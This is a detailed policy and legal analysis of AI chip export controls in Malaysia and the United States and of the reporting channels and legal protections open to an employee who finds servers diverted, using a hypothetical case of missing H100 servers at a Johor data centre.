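Malaysian law applies to the Johor operator whether or not it holds a US licence. The main statute is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which controls exports of arms and of goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Since July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) has also used it to control AI chips leaving the country. An exporter may have to notify MITI 30 days before a shipment, but the Act doesn't appear to require an operator to report servers that have already gone missing.

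### The permit and the 30-day notice

Goods on Malaysia's Strategic Items List need a permit for every export. AI chips were not on the list, so MITI relied on section 12 of the Act, which covers unlisted goods. The section applies if the authorities have told an exporter that an unlisted item will or may serve a "restricted activity", or if the exporter knows or has reason to believe this. The exporter must then notify the authorities at least 30 days before the shipment, and they decide whether it can go ahead and whether it needs a permit. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* contains the section's original wording, and the *Strategic Trade (Amendment) Act 2017* extended it to cover transshipment and transit as well as exports.

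A restricted activity means supporting the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, or dealing with people who do. Training a commercial AI model in China, such as a shopping assistant, would not clearly qualify.

On 14 July 2025 MITI applied section 12 to AI chips in its *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025*. The directive uses the same TPP thresholds as BIS, so it covers the H100 and any server containing one. MITI also asks for a re-export licence from the country of origin with each permit application. A Malaysian permit to send American chips to China therefore depends partly on BIS, which refuses such re-exports by default.

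The official texts differ on who must notify MITI. The ministry's press statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), and its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* go further than the Act.

| Text | Chips covered | When the exporter must give notice |
|---|---|---|
| Section 12 of the Act | Any unlisted item | The authorities have told the exporter of a possible restricted activity, or the exporter knows or has reason to believe it |
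| Directive | Chips above the thresholds, from any country | The exporter knows of, or reasonably suspects, a restricted activity |
| Press statement | High-performance chips of US origin | The exporter knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse the chips or use them for a restricted activity; all shipments need a permit |
| Industry guideline | Chips that meet the thresholds, or might | Before every shipment, on a form that MITI assesses |

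The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), concluded that on a plain reading an exporter must give notice only if it knows or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. This seems the safer reading for a criminal case, because the Act creates the offence and a press statement can't widen it. MITI could reply that section 12 also applies to anyone the authorities have informed, and that the directive informs every exporter that these chips may serve a restricted activity. A court would have to decide whether such a general announcement is enough. An exporter that doesn't want to litigate the question should submit the form every time.

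Adding AI chips to the Strategic Items List would settle the question, because every export would need a permit regardless of suspicion. MITI said in July 2025 that it was considering this. In April 2026, its web page *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* still dated the list's latest amendment to 2 June 2025, before the directive.

The guideline gives these maximum penalties for failing to notify:

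| | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional or with knowledge | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | A fine of RM20 million |
| Unintentional or without knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both | A fine of RM10 million |

RM20 million is roughly $5 million at about four ringgit to the dollar, more than the 12 missing servers in Johor are worth. The 2010 bill set these figures as minimums, and the 2017 amendment made them maximums. The amendment also lets officials settle some offences without prosecution, for up to half the maximum fine.

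### What happens after a loss

The duty to give notice falls on someone who intends to export. If the Johor operator itself sent the 12 servers to China after 14 July 2025 without telling MITI, it may have committed an offence, depending on what it knew and which reading of the law a court accepts. If a thief took the servers, or a dishonest manager sold them to a buyer elsewhere in Malaysia, the operator had no planned export to report.

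The operator can stay silent about the empty racks only until an official asks about them. Under the 2010 bill, the Strategic Trade Controller, the official who administers the Act, can send a notice demanding relevant information from anyone he reasonably believes has it. Anyone who ignores the notice can be imprisoned for two years. Investigators can also question employees, who must answer truthfully even if the answer incriminates them.

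Managers have another reason to act on an employee's warning. If a company commits an offence, the law treats its directors and managers as guilty too, unless they prove that they did not know about the offence and took proper care to prevent it. If the operator had illegally exported the servers, the manager who told the technician to drop the matter would find this hard to prove.

### The plan to make data centres disclose chips and power

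Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres don't have to reveal who uses them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Officials therefore often have no list of chips to compare with what is in a building.

On 12 November 2026 Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani announced that the government would legally require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The requirement was not yet in force on 24 November. According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), Johari had by then limited it to chips under US export controls, and the Digital Ministry expected to put a data centre bill before Parliament in 2027. Johari said his ministry was already gathering information on customers, but it did not yet have details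 of the operators' Chinese clients.

The plan also leaves open which companies must provide the figures. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) described disclosures by companies planning new data centres, which might not cover an existing site in Johor. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), Johari said some tenants had imported chips and later re-exported them. The owner of a data centre can read the electricity meter but may not know what a tenant imported, so a law that covered only owners would miss the tenants, who are best able to count the chips.

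Power data can reveal missing chips, but only if enough of them are missing. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the 96 chips missing in Johor would draw:

96 × 700 W = 67,200 W, or about 67 kilowatts

This leaves out cooling and the rest of each server. At 10 kilowatts per complete server, the figure used earlier, the 12 servers would draw about 120 kilowatts. All 250 servers would draw 2,500 kilowatts at full load, so the loss is slightly under 5 percent.

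A gap of that size could easily go unnoticed in the electricity bill. Suppose the 250 servers had been drawing an average of 7.5 kilowatts each, because customers don't use them at full load all the time. The total would stay the same if the remaining 238 drew 7.9 kilowatts each, and one busier customer could cause that increase. In a bigger data centre the missing servers would be even harder to notice. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). That is an average of 200 megawatts per data centre, and 120 kilowatts is 0.06 percent of that average.

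Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, called it "virtually impossible" to count a site's AI chips from its power use alone. It also pointed out that Johari had not said whether operators would have to provide models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. The criticism about counting chips is fair, but officials could still use power data to test an implausible claim. US officials compared Megaspeed's imports with the capacity of its data centres. A comparison with actual power use would be more telling, because a site can have unused capacity.

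Meters on individual racks would work much better for a case like the one in Johor. If the 12 servers had filled three racks, the power to those racks would have fallen to almost nothing on a particular day. Investigators would then also know which day's camera footage to request. But the minister has so far spoken only of a data centre's total power use.

### Enforcement in Malaysia and Singapore

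The Malaysian government's position on Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, changed several times in November 2026. On 10 November Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Two days later he said that if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, he could not see which law an investigation could be based on. On 13 November his ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips had been re-exported and had not cleared any company. By 24 November he was referring questions about a police investigation to the Home Minister.

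Johari's remark about the law was reasonable, since the Act controls exports and not the purchase or use of chips inside Malaysia. But he also said the Digital Ministry was examining whether existing laws could be used against re-exports of restricted chips. It is strange that this still needed examining 16 months after MITI had announced that all such exports needed a permit, and it suggests that the government was unsure what section 12 covers.

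None of this coverage mentions a prosecution over AI chips under the Strategic Trade Act. There may have been one, but a known conviction would have been an obvious answer to the American criticism. Malaysia's most concrete step was advisory. After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority prepared to advise data centres not to host or serve them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

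Singapore has relied more on offences of false declaration, as in the police inquiry into Megaspeed. Its *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* also defines the relevant activities in terms of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them, so it has a similar gap for ordinary AI chips. A false-declaration case avoids that gap because prosecutors must show that someone lied, for example about who would use a server, but need not prove a link to weapons or enforce American law. Because the offence requires a lie, an operator that notices a missing server and says nothing has not made a false declaration, though one that shows a supplier's inspector a server with a copied serial number may have.

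### What the Whistleblower Protection Act gives an employee

Malaysia's Whistleblower Protection Act 2010 covers employees of private companies as well as civil servants. It protects people who disclose "improper conduct", which includes criminal offences, to an enforcement agency. *An overview of the Whistleblower Protection Act 2010*, an official summary from the government's legal affairs division (BHEUU), defines an enforcement agency as any agency with powers of investigation and enforcement. For a suspected illegal export, the customs department and the police are the clearest choices, because the Strategic Trade Act authorises both to enforce it. MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat specialises in these exports, but an employee should ask whether it counts as an enforcement agency before giving it her name.

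The Act protects the employee in three ways. The agency must keep her identity, workplace and other personal details confidential. She is immune from civil and criminal action for making the disclosure, so her employer can't sue her for it. The Act also prohibits "detrimental action" such as dismissal. According to Malaysiakini's *Whistleblower Protection Act 2010*, a court can cancel a punishment and restore lost benefits, and an employee who fears harm at work can ask the agency to apply for her relocation.

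The employee can lose this protection if she took part in the misconduct. The 2010 text also withdrew it for statements she knew to be false and for reports made mainly to avoid dismissal or discipline. If she reports only after her employer has begun disciplinary proceedings, the employer can therefore argue that this was her main motive.

The lower house of Parliament passed amendments to the Whistleblower Protection Act on 22 July 2025. The most important one removes a clause in section 6 that denied protection if another written law prohibited the disclosure. The old clause affected information covered by the Official Secrets Act, as an MP explained in The Sun's *Whistleblower Protection Act amendments boost legal safeguards* (2025). The amendments also create a committee to oversee the Act, according to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency. It is unclear whether the amendments had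 come into force by December 2026, so an employee should check before relying on them.

Another amendment adds the word "wilfully" to the rule on taking part in misconduct. This could help a technician who unplugged servers because her manager said they were going for repair. But according to The Star's *Govt urged to address ambiguity in Whistleblower Protection Act amendments* (2025), Transparency International Malaysia warned that the word is ambiguous and could lead to penalties for people who report wrongdoing. For instance, someone who changed labels on a manager's orders knew what she was doing, even if she didn't know why. The anti-corruption group C4 Center similarly argued in *Amendments to Whistleblower Protection Act 2010* that officials have discretion without enough guidance on how to use it, and that people who can't tell whether they will be protected may not come forward.

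A report to a newspaper or to BIS gets no protection under the Act, because neither is a Malaysian enforcement agency. Leong (2021), a policy paper on the Act's weaknesses, defines enforcement agencies the same way. The Act's confidentiality rules bind the whistleblower as well as the officials who receive her disclosure, so if she reports to an agency and then repeats the details to a journalist, she could commit an offence and lose her protection. The same might apply to a later report to BIS, and US whistleblower law has limited reach abroad.

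Few Malaysians seem to use the system. Leong reported that whistleblowers accounted for 0.3 percent of the cases reported to the country's anti-corruption commission, and contrasted this with the United States, where they uncovered more than 46 percent of fraud cases. The two figures measure different things, so the real gap may be smaller, but 0.3 percent is still very low.

### The technician's options in Johor

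So far the technician has told only her manager, not an enforcement agency, so the Act doesn't protect her. If the company dismissed her now for raising the matter, she would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

She should therefore report to customs or the police soon, before any disciplinary dispute begins. She needs only a reasonable belief that someone has committed an offence. But if she reports only that American chips may have gone to China, an official who reads section 12 narrowly might see no Malaysian offence and therefore no improper conduct. She should also report that the empty racks and altered labels may point to theft, an export without a permit, or false customs papers.

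Confidentiality will help her less than if she had told nobody, because her manager knows she noticed the missing servers and will probably guess that she reported them. The ban on retaliation matters more to her. She should keep a dated record of the stock-take and her conversation with the manager, in case she is dismissed and has to show that her report was the reason.

Customs can check whether anyone declared 12 servers for export, and the police can ask the repair shop whether it has them. Neither agency has to tell BIS, so if the technician wants the American authorities to know, the safest course is to ask the Malaysian agency to pass the information on, or to get a lawyer's advice before contacting BIS herself.

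## Channels and protections for an insider today

If the 12 servers had disappeared from a data centre in California instead of Johor, the technician would have five federal channels for reporting it. BIS's tip line is the only one that clearly covers AI chips sent to China, but it offers her no reward and no protection for her job. The other four offer more, but they cover chip diversion only if it overlaps with another offence.

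| Channel | Does it cover chips diverted to China? | Reward | Its own ban on retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS tip line | Yes | None | None |
| Treasury programme | Only if the case also involves sanctions, bank secrecy or another law on its list | 10 to 30 percent of penalties collected | Yes |
| Justice Department corporate programme | Export controls aren't on its list; customs fraud is | A share of forfeited assets, at the department's discretion | None |
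| False Claims Act suit | Only if someone cheated the government out of money or property | Usually 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers | Yes |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Only if there was a securities violation, such as misleading investors | 10 to 30 percent of penalties collected | Yes |

### BIS's tip line

The technician can use BIS's *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form* or leave a message on the agency's hotline. The form accepts documents and photographs, so she could attach the stock-take list and pictures of the altered labels. She can remain anonymous, but BIS warns that it may not be able to investigate an anonymous tip properly without enough detail. She could include the serial numbers of the missing servers and the day each one last appeared on the network, which an agent could check.

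If an insider gives her name, BIS treats it as confidential under ECRA, and the name is generally exempt from freedom of information requests. She can also ask BIS to limit which of its staff see it. But prosecutors may need her as a witness.

Berkeley Lab's *How does the government learn about export violations* calls employee tips "a surprisingly common source of leads". But BIS has few people to follow up on them abroad. Grunewald (2025) wrote in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that a single officer was responsible for investigations and inspections across Southeast Asia and Australasia.

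### The gap in the Treasury's programme

FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives banks' suspicious activity reports, also runs a whistleblower programme. Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code, an informant can receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected if her information leads to a case with more than $1 million in penalties. The programme covers violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA, the basis for most US sanctions), the Trading With the Enemy Act and a law on foreign drug traffickers, but not violations of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

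Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) likewise concludes that FinCEN's proposed rule would not cover Commerce's export controls. whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) notes that the government used to bring some export cases under IEEPA. That doesn't help with AI chips, because BIS began restricting them in 2022, four years after Congress passed ECRA.

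Because of this gap, an informant's eligibility for a reward can depend on who bought the chips. Grunewald mentions a reported diversion of servers with nearly 9,000 H100 chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. An informant in such a case could qualify for a reward if the buyer were under Treasury sanctions, but someone who reported the same number of chips going to an unsanctioned buyer in China would get none.

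An informant can sometimes get a share of an export penalty indirectly. The statute also pays for a "related action", a case that another authority brings on the basis of the same information. According to the National Law Review, the head of export enforcement at Commerce wrote in a memo that informants might receive 10 to 30 percent of export penalties if their tip also produced a qualifying sanctions or bank secrecy case. Suppose a tip leads the Treasury to fine a bank $2 million for failing to report a smuggler's payments, and BIS to fine the smuggler $6.7 million, the maximum calculated earlier for 12 servers. If the government collects both fines, the award would be between:

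10% × $8.7 million = $870,000

30% × $8.7 million = $2.61 million

If BIS alone brought a case, the Treasury would pay nothing. National Law Review's *What's that Sound?* (2026) notes that the Bank Secrecy Act generally applies to financial institutions, so the cloud operator would rarely be the target. The technician in the example is unlikely to have evidence against a bank. A bookkeeper might, if she could show that the bank had ignored payments like those EarthMade allegedly received.

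FinCEN wasn't yet paying awards in May 2026. Its *Whistleblower Program* states that payments will begin once the rule is final, and the public could comment on the proposal until 1 June. Under FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), an informant wouldn't need first-hand knowledge, so the technician could pass on what a driver had told her about a delivery. But compliance and audit staff would generally have to wait 120 days before going to FinCEN, according to Akin Gump's *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives and Anti-Retaliation Protections*.

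The proposal may also deny awards to some people who tell their employer first. The statute rewards information given to an employer, but the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, argues that FinCEN's definition of a "voluntary" report could disqualify some of these people (National Law Review, *FinCEN’s Proposed Rule*, 2026). Until the final rule settles the point, an employee who hopes for an award should report to FinCEN soon after reporting internally.

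A tip to the Treasury can reach the right investigators even when no award is available. FinCEN shares information with the Justice Department section that prosecutes export crimes, and under the proposed rule it could also share tips with BIS, according to Mayer Brown (2026). But an informant who cares mainly about the missing chips has little reason to go through the Treasury.

### The Justice Department's awards

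The Justice Department's Criminal Division pays informants a share of the assets that criminals forfeit. The department's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*, updated on 31 July 2026, lists sanctions offences and "trade, tariff, and customs fraud" among the subjects it covers, but not export controls. However, a law firm tells potential informants in a National Law Review overview that the programme covers export controls on microchips and servers.

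The official list is the better guide, though its scope is open to some interpretation. In Operation Gatekeeper, for example, the shipping papers allegedly described AI chips as "adapters", which an informant could call customs fraud. The department has sole discretion over every award, so it would decide whether to accept this argument.

In July 2026, the Department of Justice widened eligibility for its whistleblower awards. Until then, someone who could have claimed from another federal programme was ineligible. According to Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program’s Bar on “Other Program” Claimants*, the department now excludes only people who actually receive an award elsewhere for the same misconduct. An employee who isn't sure which law the smugglers broke can therefore file with several agencies. Sidley reports that much of the programme is otherwise unchanged.

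Several details in the original guidance, the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024), would matter to people in a data centre:

- The information must lead to forfeitures of more than $1 million in net proceeds.
- An employee who first reports internally has 120 days to give the department the same information and can keep the date of her internal report.
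- Someone who took a meaningful part in the crime gets nothing, but the department can make an exception for a person with a minimal role, such as a technician who unplugged servers on a manager's orders.
- Compliance staff are normally excluded, but not if they reasonably believe that reporting is necessary to prevent a crime likely to harm national security.

The last exception could have helped a member of Super Micro's compliance team who believed that a director was getting shipments released to China. It affects only the award, since the guidance does not stop a compliance officer from reporting a crime without one.

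On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced another programme, which pays an up-front award for tips that lead to criminal charges. This is an improvement on other programmes, where informants often wait years for a penalty to become final. But the programme covers fraud, and it is unclear whether false papers for a chip shipment would qualify.

### Cheating the government or investors

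The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. It covers false claims for payment and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* explains, concealing or improperly avoiding an obligation to pay the government. Smuggling a server to China involves neither. The smuggler may eventually owe a fine, but courts have generally held that a fine that hasn't yet been imposed isn't an obligation under the Act.

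A suit becomes possible if the government was also a customer. For example, if an American operator sent 12 servers abroad and then charged a federal agency for using them, the technician could sue over the false bills, although the chips would be only part of the case. However, Grunewald reported in June 2025 that a federal judge in Florida had ruled such suits unconstitutional and that the decision was under appeal.

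Securities law is more likely to apply, because Nvidia, Super Micro and several cloud companies are listed in the United States. A listed company can mislead investors by hiding where its revenue comes from or by claiming controls it doesn't have. Losing 12 servers would hardly matter to investors in a large company, but it would matter a great deal if smuggling lay behind the sales to a customer that supplied 5% of revenue, as Company-1 did for Super Micro. An employee who knew that executives were concealing such a problem could report it to the SEC as well as BIS.

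### Protection against dismissal

The United States has no single law that protects private employees who report crimes. The *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* by the Congressional Research Service lists separate laws for subjects such as clean air, commercial vehicles and consumer products. ECRA does not ban retaliation, though the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would add a ban. The technician therefore has to find another law that covers her report.

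The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies. It covers reports of shareholder fraud, certain other frauds and breaches of SEC rules, including reports to a supervisor. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1514A, it also applies to subsidiaries whose figures appear in the listed company's consolidated accounts. An employee normally has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department about retaliation. Her original report should explain why she thinks the company is deceiving shareholders, because a memo that mentions only missing chips might not qualify.

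The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her manager and gets fired before she contacts the SEC can't use it.

The Treasury's statute protects employees who report to the government, and also those who tell a supervisor about conduct they reasonably believe to be money laundering. If EarthMade's bookkeeper had reported the payments from the Malaysian shipping companies as possible laundering, she would have had a claim against EarthMade if it fired her for doing so. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees. Most bank and credit union employees have to use separate laws. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §3730*, the False Claims Act has similar remedies for people punished for trying to stop a fraud on the government, and gives them three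 years to sue.

State law can matter more than any of these. California protects an employee who tells the government or a supervisor about a suspected breach of any federal or state law, including the EAR. This protection covers employees at Nvidia, Super Micro and EarthMade. In Texas, where Hao Global was based, the general rule protects a private-sector employee fired for refusing to commit a crime, but not one fired for reporting someone else's crime.

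Federal criminal law is a last resort. Anyone who deliberately harms a person's livelihood because that person gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime can go to prison for up to ten years. The law covers a tip to a BIS agent about smuggled chips. But an insider can't use it to get her job back, because only prosecutors can bring the charge, and they rarely do.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

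Customer lists, server locations and rental contracts can all be trade secrets, and most technicians have signed confidentiality agreements covering them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives technicians immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose such information in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include such information in a court document filed under seal. An employer whose confidentiality agreement doesn't mention this immunity can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee in a federal trade-secret case.

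The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to a journalist or to a supplier such as Nvidia. It doesn't appear to cover disclosures to a Malaysian official either, because the law refers only to American governments. It also doesn't excuse breaking into files, so a technician who photographs the racks she works on is in a much better position than one who borrows a colleague's password to read sales contracts.

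The employer might sue for breach of contract instead of theft of trade secrets. An SEC rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to impede reports to the SEC, and employees can't sign away their rights under the Treasury's statute. ECRA has no equivalent. American courts often won't enforce a contract that would prevent someone from reporting a crime, but the technician might have to pay a lawyer to establish that the contract is unenforceable.

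### Liu v. Siemens and employees abroad

Most of these protections do not apply outside the United States. The leading case is Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in August 2014. Liu, a Taiwanese citizen, was a compliance officer for Siemens's healthcare business in China. He alleged that employees were making corrupt payments to sell medical equipment in China and North Korea. He raised this internally, and said the company then reduced his responsibilities and later fired him. After that, he reported to the SEC and sued Siemens under the Dodd-Frank Act.

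The court dismissed his case without deciding whether Siemens had retaliated. It relied on a presumption that US statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and found no such indication in Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation. The employee, the employer, the alleged corruption and his firing were all foreign. Siemens had shares listed in New York, but the court considered that link too weak.

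Liu also pointed out that SEC rules allow people abroad to receive awards. The court replied that paying a foreign informant is different from regulating how a foreign company treats its staff. As a result, the United States can encourage someone abroad to report misconduct without protecting her from retaliation. In 2022 another appeals court refused to apply the Sarbanes-Oxley protections to a lawyer who had worked for Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong, so even working for a company with an American parent may not be enough to qualify for protection.

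The Treasury's programme has the same weakness. The Commerce memo emphasised that people abroad can receive awards, but the statute's ban on retaliation doesn't mention foreign workplaces. A court that followed Liu would probably not apply it in Malaysia. The criminal law against retaliating against an informant is an exception, because Congress expressly extended it to conduct abroad. US prosecutors could in theory charge the Johor manager for firing the technician over a tip to BIS, but they would need to get him into an American courtroom.

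The technician in Johor therefore has no realistic way to sue her employer in the United States. She has to rely on Malaysian law, which doesn't cover reports to BIS. An American cloud company with staff in Malaysia could protect them better by promising in their contracts not to retaliate for reports to US authorities.

### Do the AI whistleblower laws cover chips?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must update the person who made the report monthly and inform its officers and directors quarterly, excluding any who are accused in the report.

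A cloud operator that only rents out servers isn't a developer, even if a customer trains a model on them. The Johor operator's 2,000 H100 chips would also be slow to reach the threshold. At 16-bit precision each can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that:

2,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.27 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

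Large technology companies that both train models and rent out chips must provide the channel. But SB 53 protects only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report a breach of SB 53 itself or a specific danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A technician who counts servers would rarely qualify for protection, and the loss of 12 servers would rarely meet that definition. California's general law on reporting crimes would help her far more.

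The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025, would cover more people because it isn't limited to developers of large models. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law "related to" the development, deployment or use of AI, a serious danger to public safety or national security, or a security lapse that could let someone steal emerging AI technology. A court could easily regard missing AI chips as such a lapse, and smuggling them as a breach related to AI. But the bill doesn't mention export controls, so an employer could argue that the EAR regulate hardware rather than AI.

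The Senate bill and its House companion both went to committee. Neither is in force, and both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes the legislation first. If the sponsors reintroduce the legislation, they could settle the argument by adding ECRA to the list of laws. They would also need to state that the protection applies abroad, because a court following Liu would otherwise exclude most people who work at foreign data centres.

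### An internal channel from intake to decision

Internal channels matter because most employees, like the technician in Johor, tell a manager first. An internal report also gives the company a financial reason to act, because the Justice Department may decline to prosecute a company that reports itself within 120 days of receiving one. Sidley notes that this can apply even if the employee has already gone to the department. According to the department's page, however, the company must come forward before prosecutors contact it.

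But 120 days is much too long for the first steps. No export law sets a timetable for an internal channel, so the periods below are suggestions based on how quickly evidence disappears.

| Time after the report | What the company does | In the Johor example |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Records the report, gives the reporter a reference number and stops the deletion of records | Saves camera footage, door logs, network logs and purchase records |
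| Within 2 days | Sends someone from outside the site's management to check the facts | Calls the repair shop and the other buildings; compares the electronic identities of the relabelled servers with the purchase records |
| Within 3 days | Stops related equipment from leaving, unless the check has explained the loss | Holds all outgoing servers and isolates the three with altered labels |
| Within 7 days | Decides in writing whom to notify | Considers the police, customs, the supplier and BIS |
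| Within 14 days, then monthly | Tells the reporter what it has done | Confirms that it has saved the records and interviewed the manager |

The company can notify BIS first and investigate afterwards, so it doesn't need to find the servers by the seventh day. If it decides not to notify anyone, the person responsible should write down why. An honest reason, such as a repair shop's confirmation that it has all 12 machines, protects the company, though some companies will avoid writing one down because investigators may later read it.

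Preserving records also depends on what the company kept before the report arrived. Suppose the operator counts its servers every 90 days, and its cameras overwrite their footage after 30. If a theft can happen on any day with equal probability, the footage will already be gone by the next count in two-thirds of cases:

(90 − 30) ÷ 90 = 2/3

The operator should therefore keep footage for at least as long as the interval between counts, or count more often.

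The person who receives reports shouldn't earn commission on rentals or answer to someone who does. A sales manager who might lose an 800-chip customer has a reason to accept the first innocent explanation. The recipient also needs the power to inspect any rack and stop a shipment. Only the independent directors should be able to release a disputed shipment, so that executives can't work to get a hold lifted, as two at Super Micro allegedly did.

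Feedback gives the reporter a reason to wait before going outside the company. European Union law requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Servers can be resold several times in three months, so an operator should respond faster. The operator shouldn't share every detail with the reporter, because word could reach the suspects. A two-way anonymous mailbox lets investigators ask the reporter questions, such as which rack was empty, without learning who the reporter is.

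SB 53's rule of withholding a report from the executive it accuses is sensible, but it works only when the report names the right person. It would not have kept a report about Megaspeed from Jensen Huang if the reporter didn't know about his conflict of interest. Sending every serious diversion report to an independent director, whether or not anyone suspects a conflict, would be safer.

An operator controlled by its owner may have no independent director to whom an insider can report. An outside law firm doesn't solve this if the owner pays the firm and can tell it to stop. The chip supplier could instead require the operator, as a condition of sale, to post a notice with the supplier's hotline at every site. The supplier would then learn of missing servers from someone other than the owner and could refuse further deliveries. Because the supplier also has sales to protect, the notice should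 include the authorities' contact details too.

### Practical risks for the reporter

Even a well-run channel can't hide the technician's identity from her manager, because he already knows what she found. Documents and photographs can also identify her. Company systems record who opened, printed or copied a file, and a phone photograph may contain the time and place it was taken. She should use her own device and internet connection to contact a lawyer or an agency. She should also keep the original photographs, because the data that could identify her also help to prove when she took them.

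She should take as little material as possible. Twelve serial numbers, the stock-take list and photos of the labels will usually be enough for an investigator to start. Copying the whole customer database would expose people who have nothing to do with the case and give the employer a plausible reason to dismiss her.

An insider can breach export law by sharing some technical files. A list of serial numbers isn't controlled technology, but chip designs and certain manufacturing or security documents may be. Emailing them to a foreign journalist could be an unlicensed export. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which the law firm's overview calls a "deemed export". She should describe such documents to BIS and let the agents request them.

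An employee on a work visa could lose her right to stay along with her job. In the United States, someone with an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A retaliation case takes far longer, so even a worker who wins may already have left the country. A special visa exists for important witnesses, but a law enforcement agency has to apply for it and few are available each year. She should ask an immigration lawyer about her options before she reports.

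An insider's relatives in China may be at greater risk than the insider. The Chinese government, the alleged buyer in the EarthMade case, could easily pressure them. China's Data Security Law forbids people in the country from giving data stored there to a foreign law enforcement agency without official permission. An engineer in a Shanghai data centre who recognised diverted servers could therefore break Chinese law by sending BIS their serial numbers. Someone in this position should get advice from outside the country before sending anything, and should tell investigators about relatives when first contacting them.

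That advice is harder to pay for in a chip case than in a securities case. Lawyers often represent SEC informants for a share of the award, but a BIS tip has no award to share. Under the Treasury's statute, an informant who wants to claim an award anonymously must have a lawyer. Retaliation laws may make the employer pay her legal fees if she wins, but she needs the money much earlier. A few non-profit groups offer free or subsidised help. If she can't get that help, an hour with an employment lawyer before the first report is probably the best use of limited savings, because the order in which she contacts her manager, the SEC and BIS can determine which protections she has.

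## The Stop Stealing our Chips Act and paid whistleblowing

An insider who tells BIS about smuggled chips gets no reward today, and export law doesn't protect her job. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would change both by amending ECRA. Senators Mike Rounds (R-SD) and Mark Warner (D-VA) introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026. It had not become law by early December 2026.

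Despite its name, the Act covers any violation of ECRA, so someone could also claim an award for reporting illegal exports of machine tools. It would pay people who choose to report violations, without requiring anyone to do so. The scheme is modelled on an SEC programme that Congress created in 2010.

### Where the legislation stands

In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee endorsed a proposal to urge BIS to create rewards for reports of illegal chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). The Act would require BIS to create such rewards.

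An amendment from Rounds replaced the bill's whole text on the day of the Senate vote (Congress.wiki, 2026), so older descriptions of the bill are partly out of date. Even the sponsors' announcement, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), says informants will receive an update every 30 days, as in the 2025 version. The Senate lengthened that interval to 90 days.

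The House has its own bill, from Representatives Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The full House had not voted on it by June, and there was no sign of a vote by early December.

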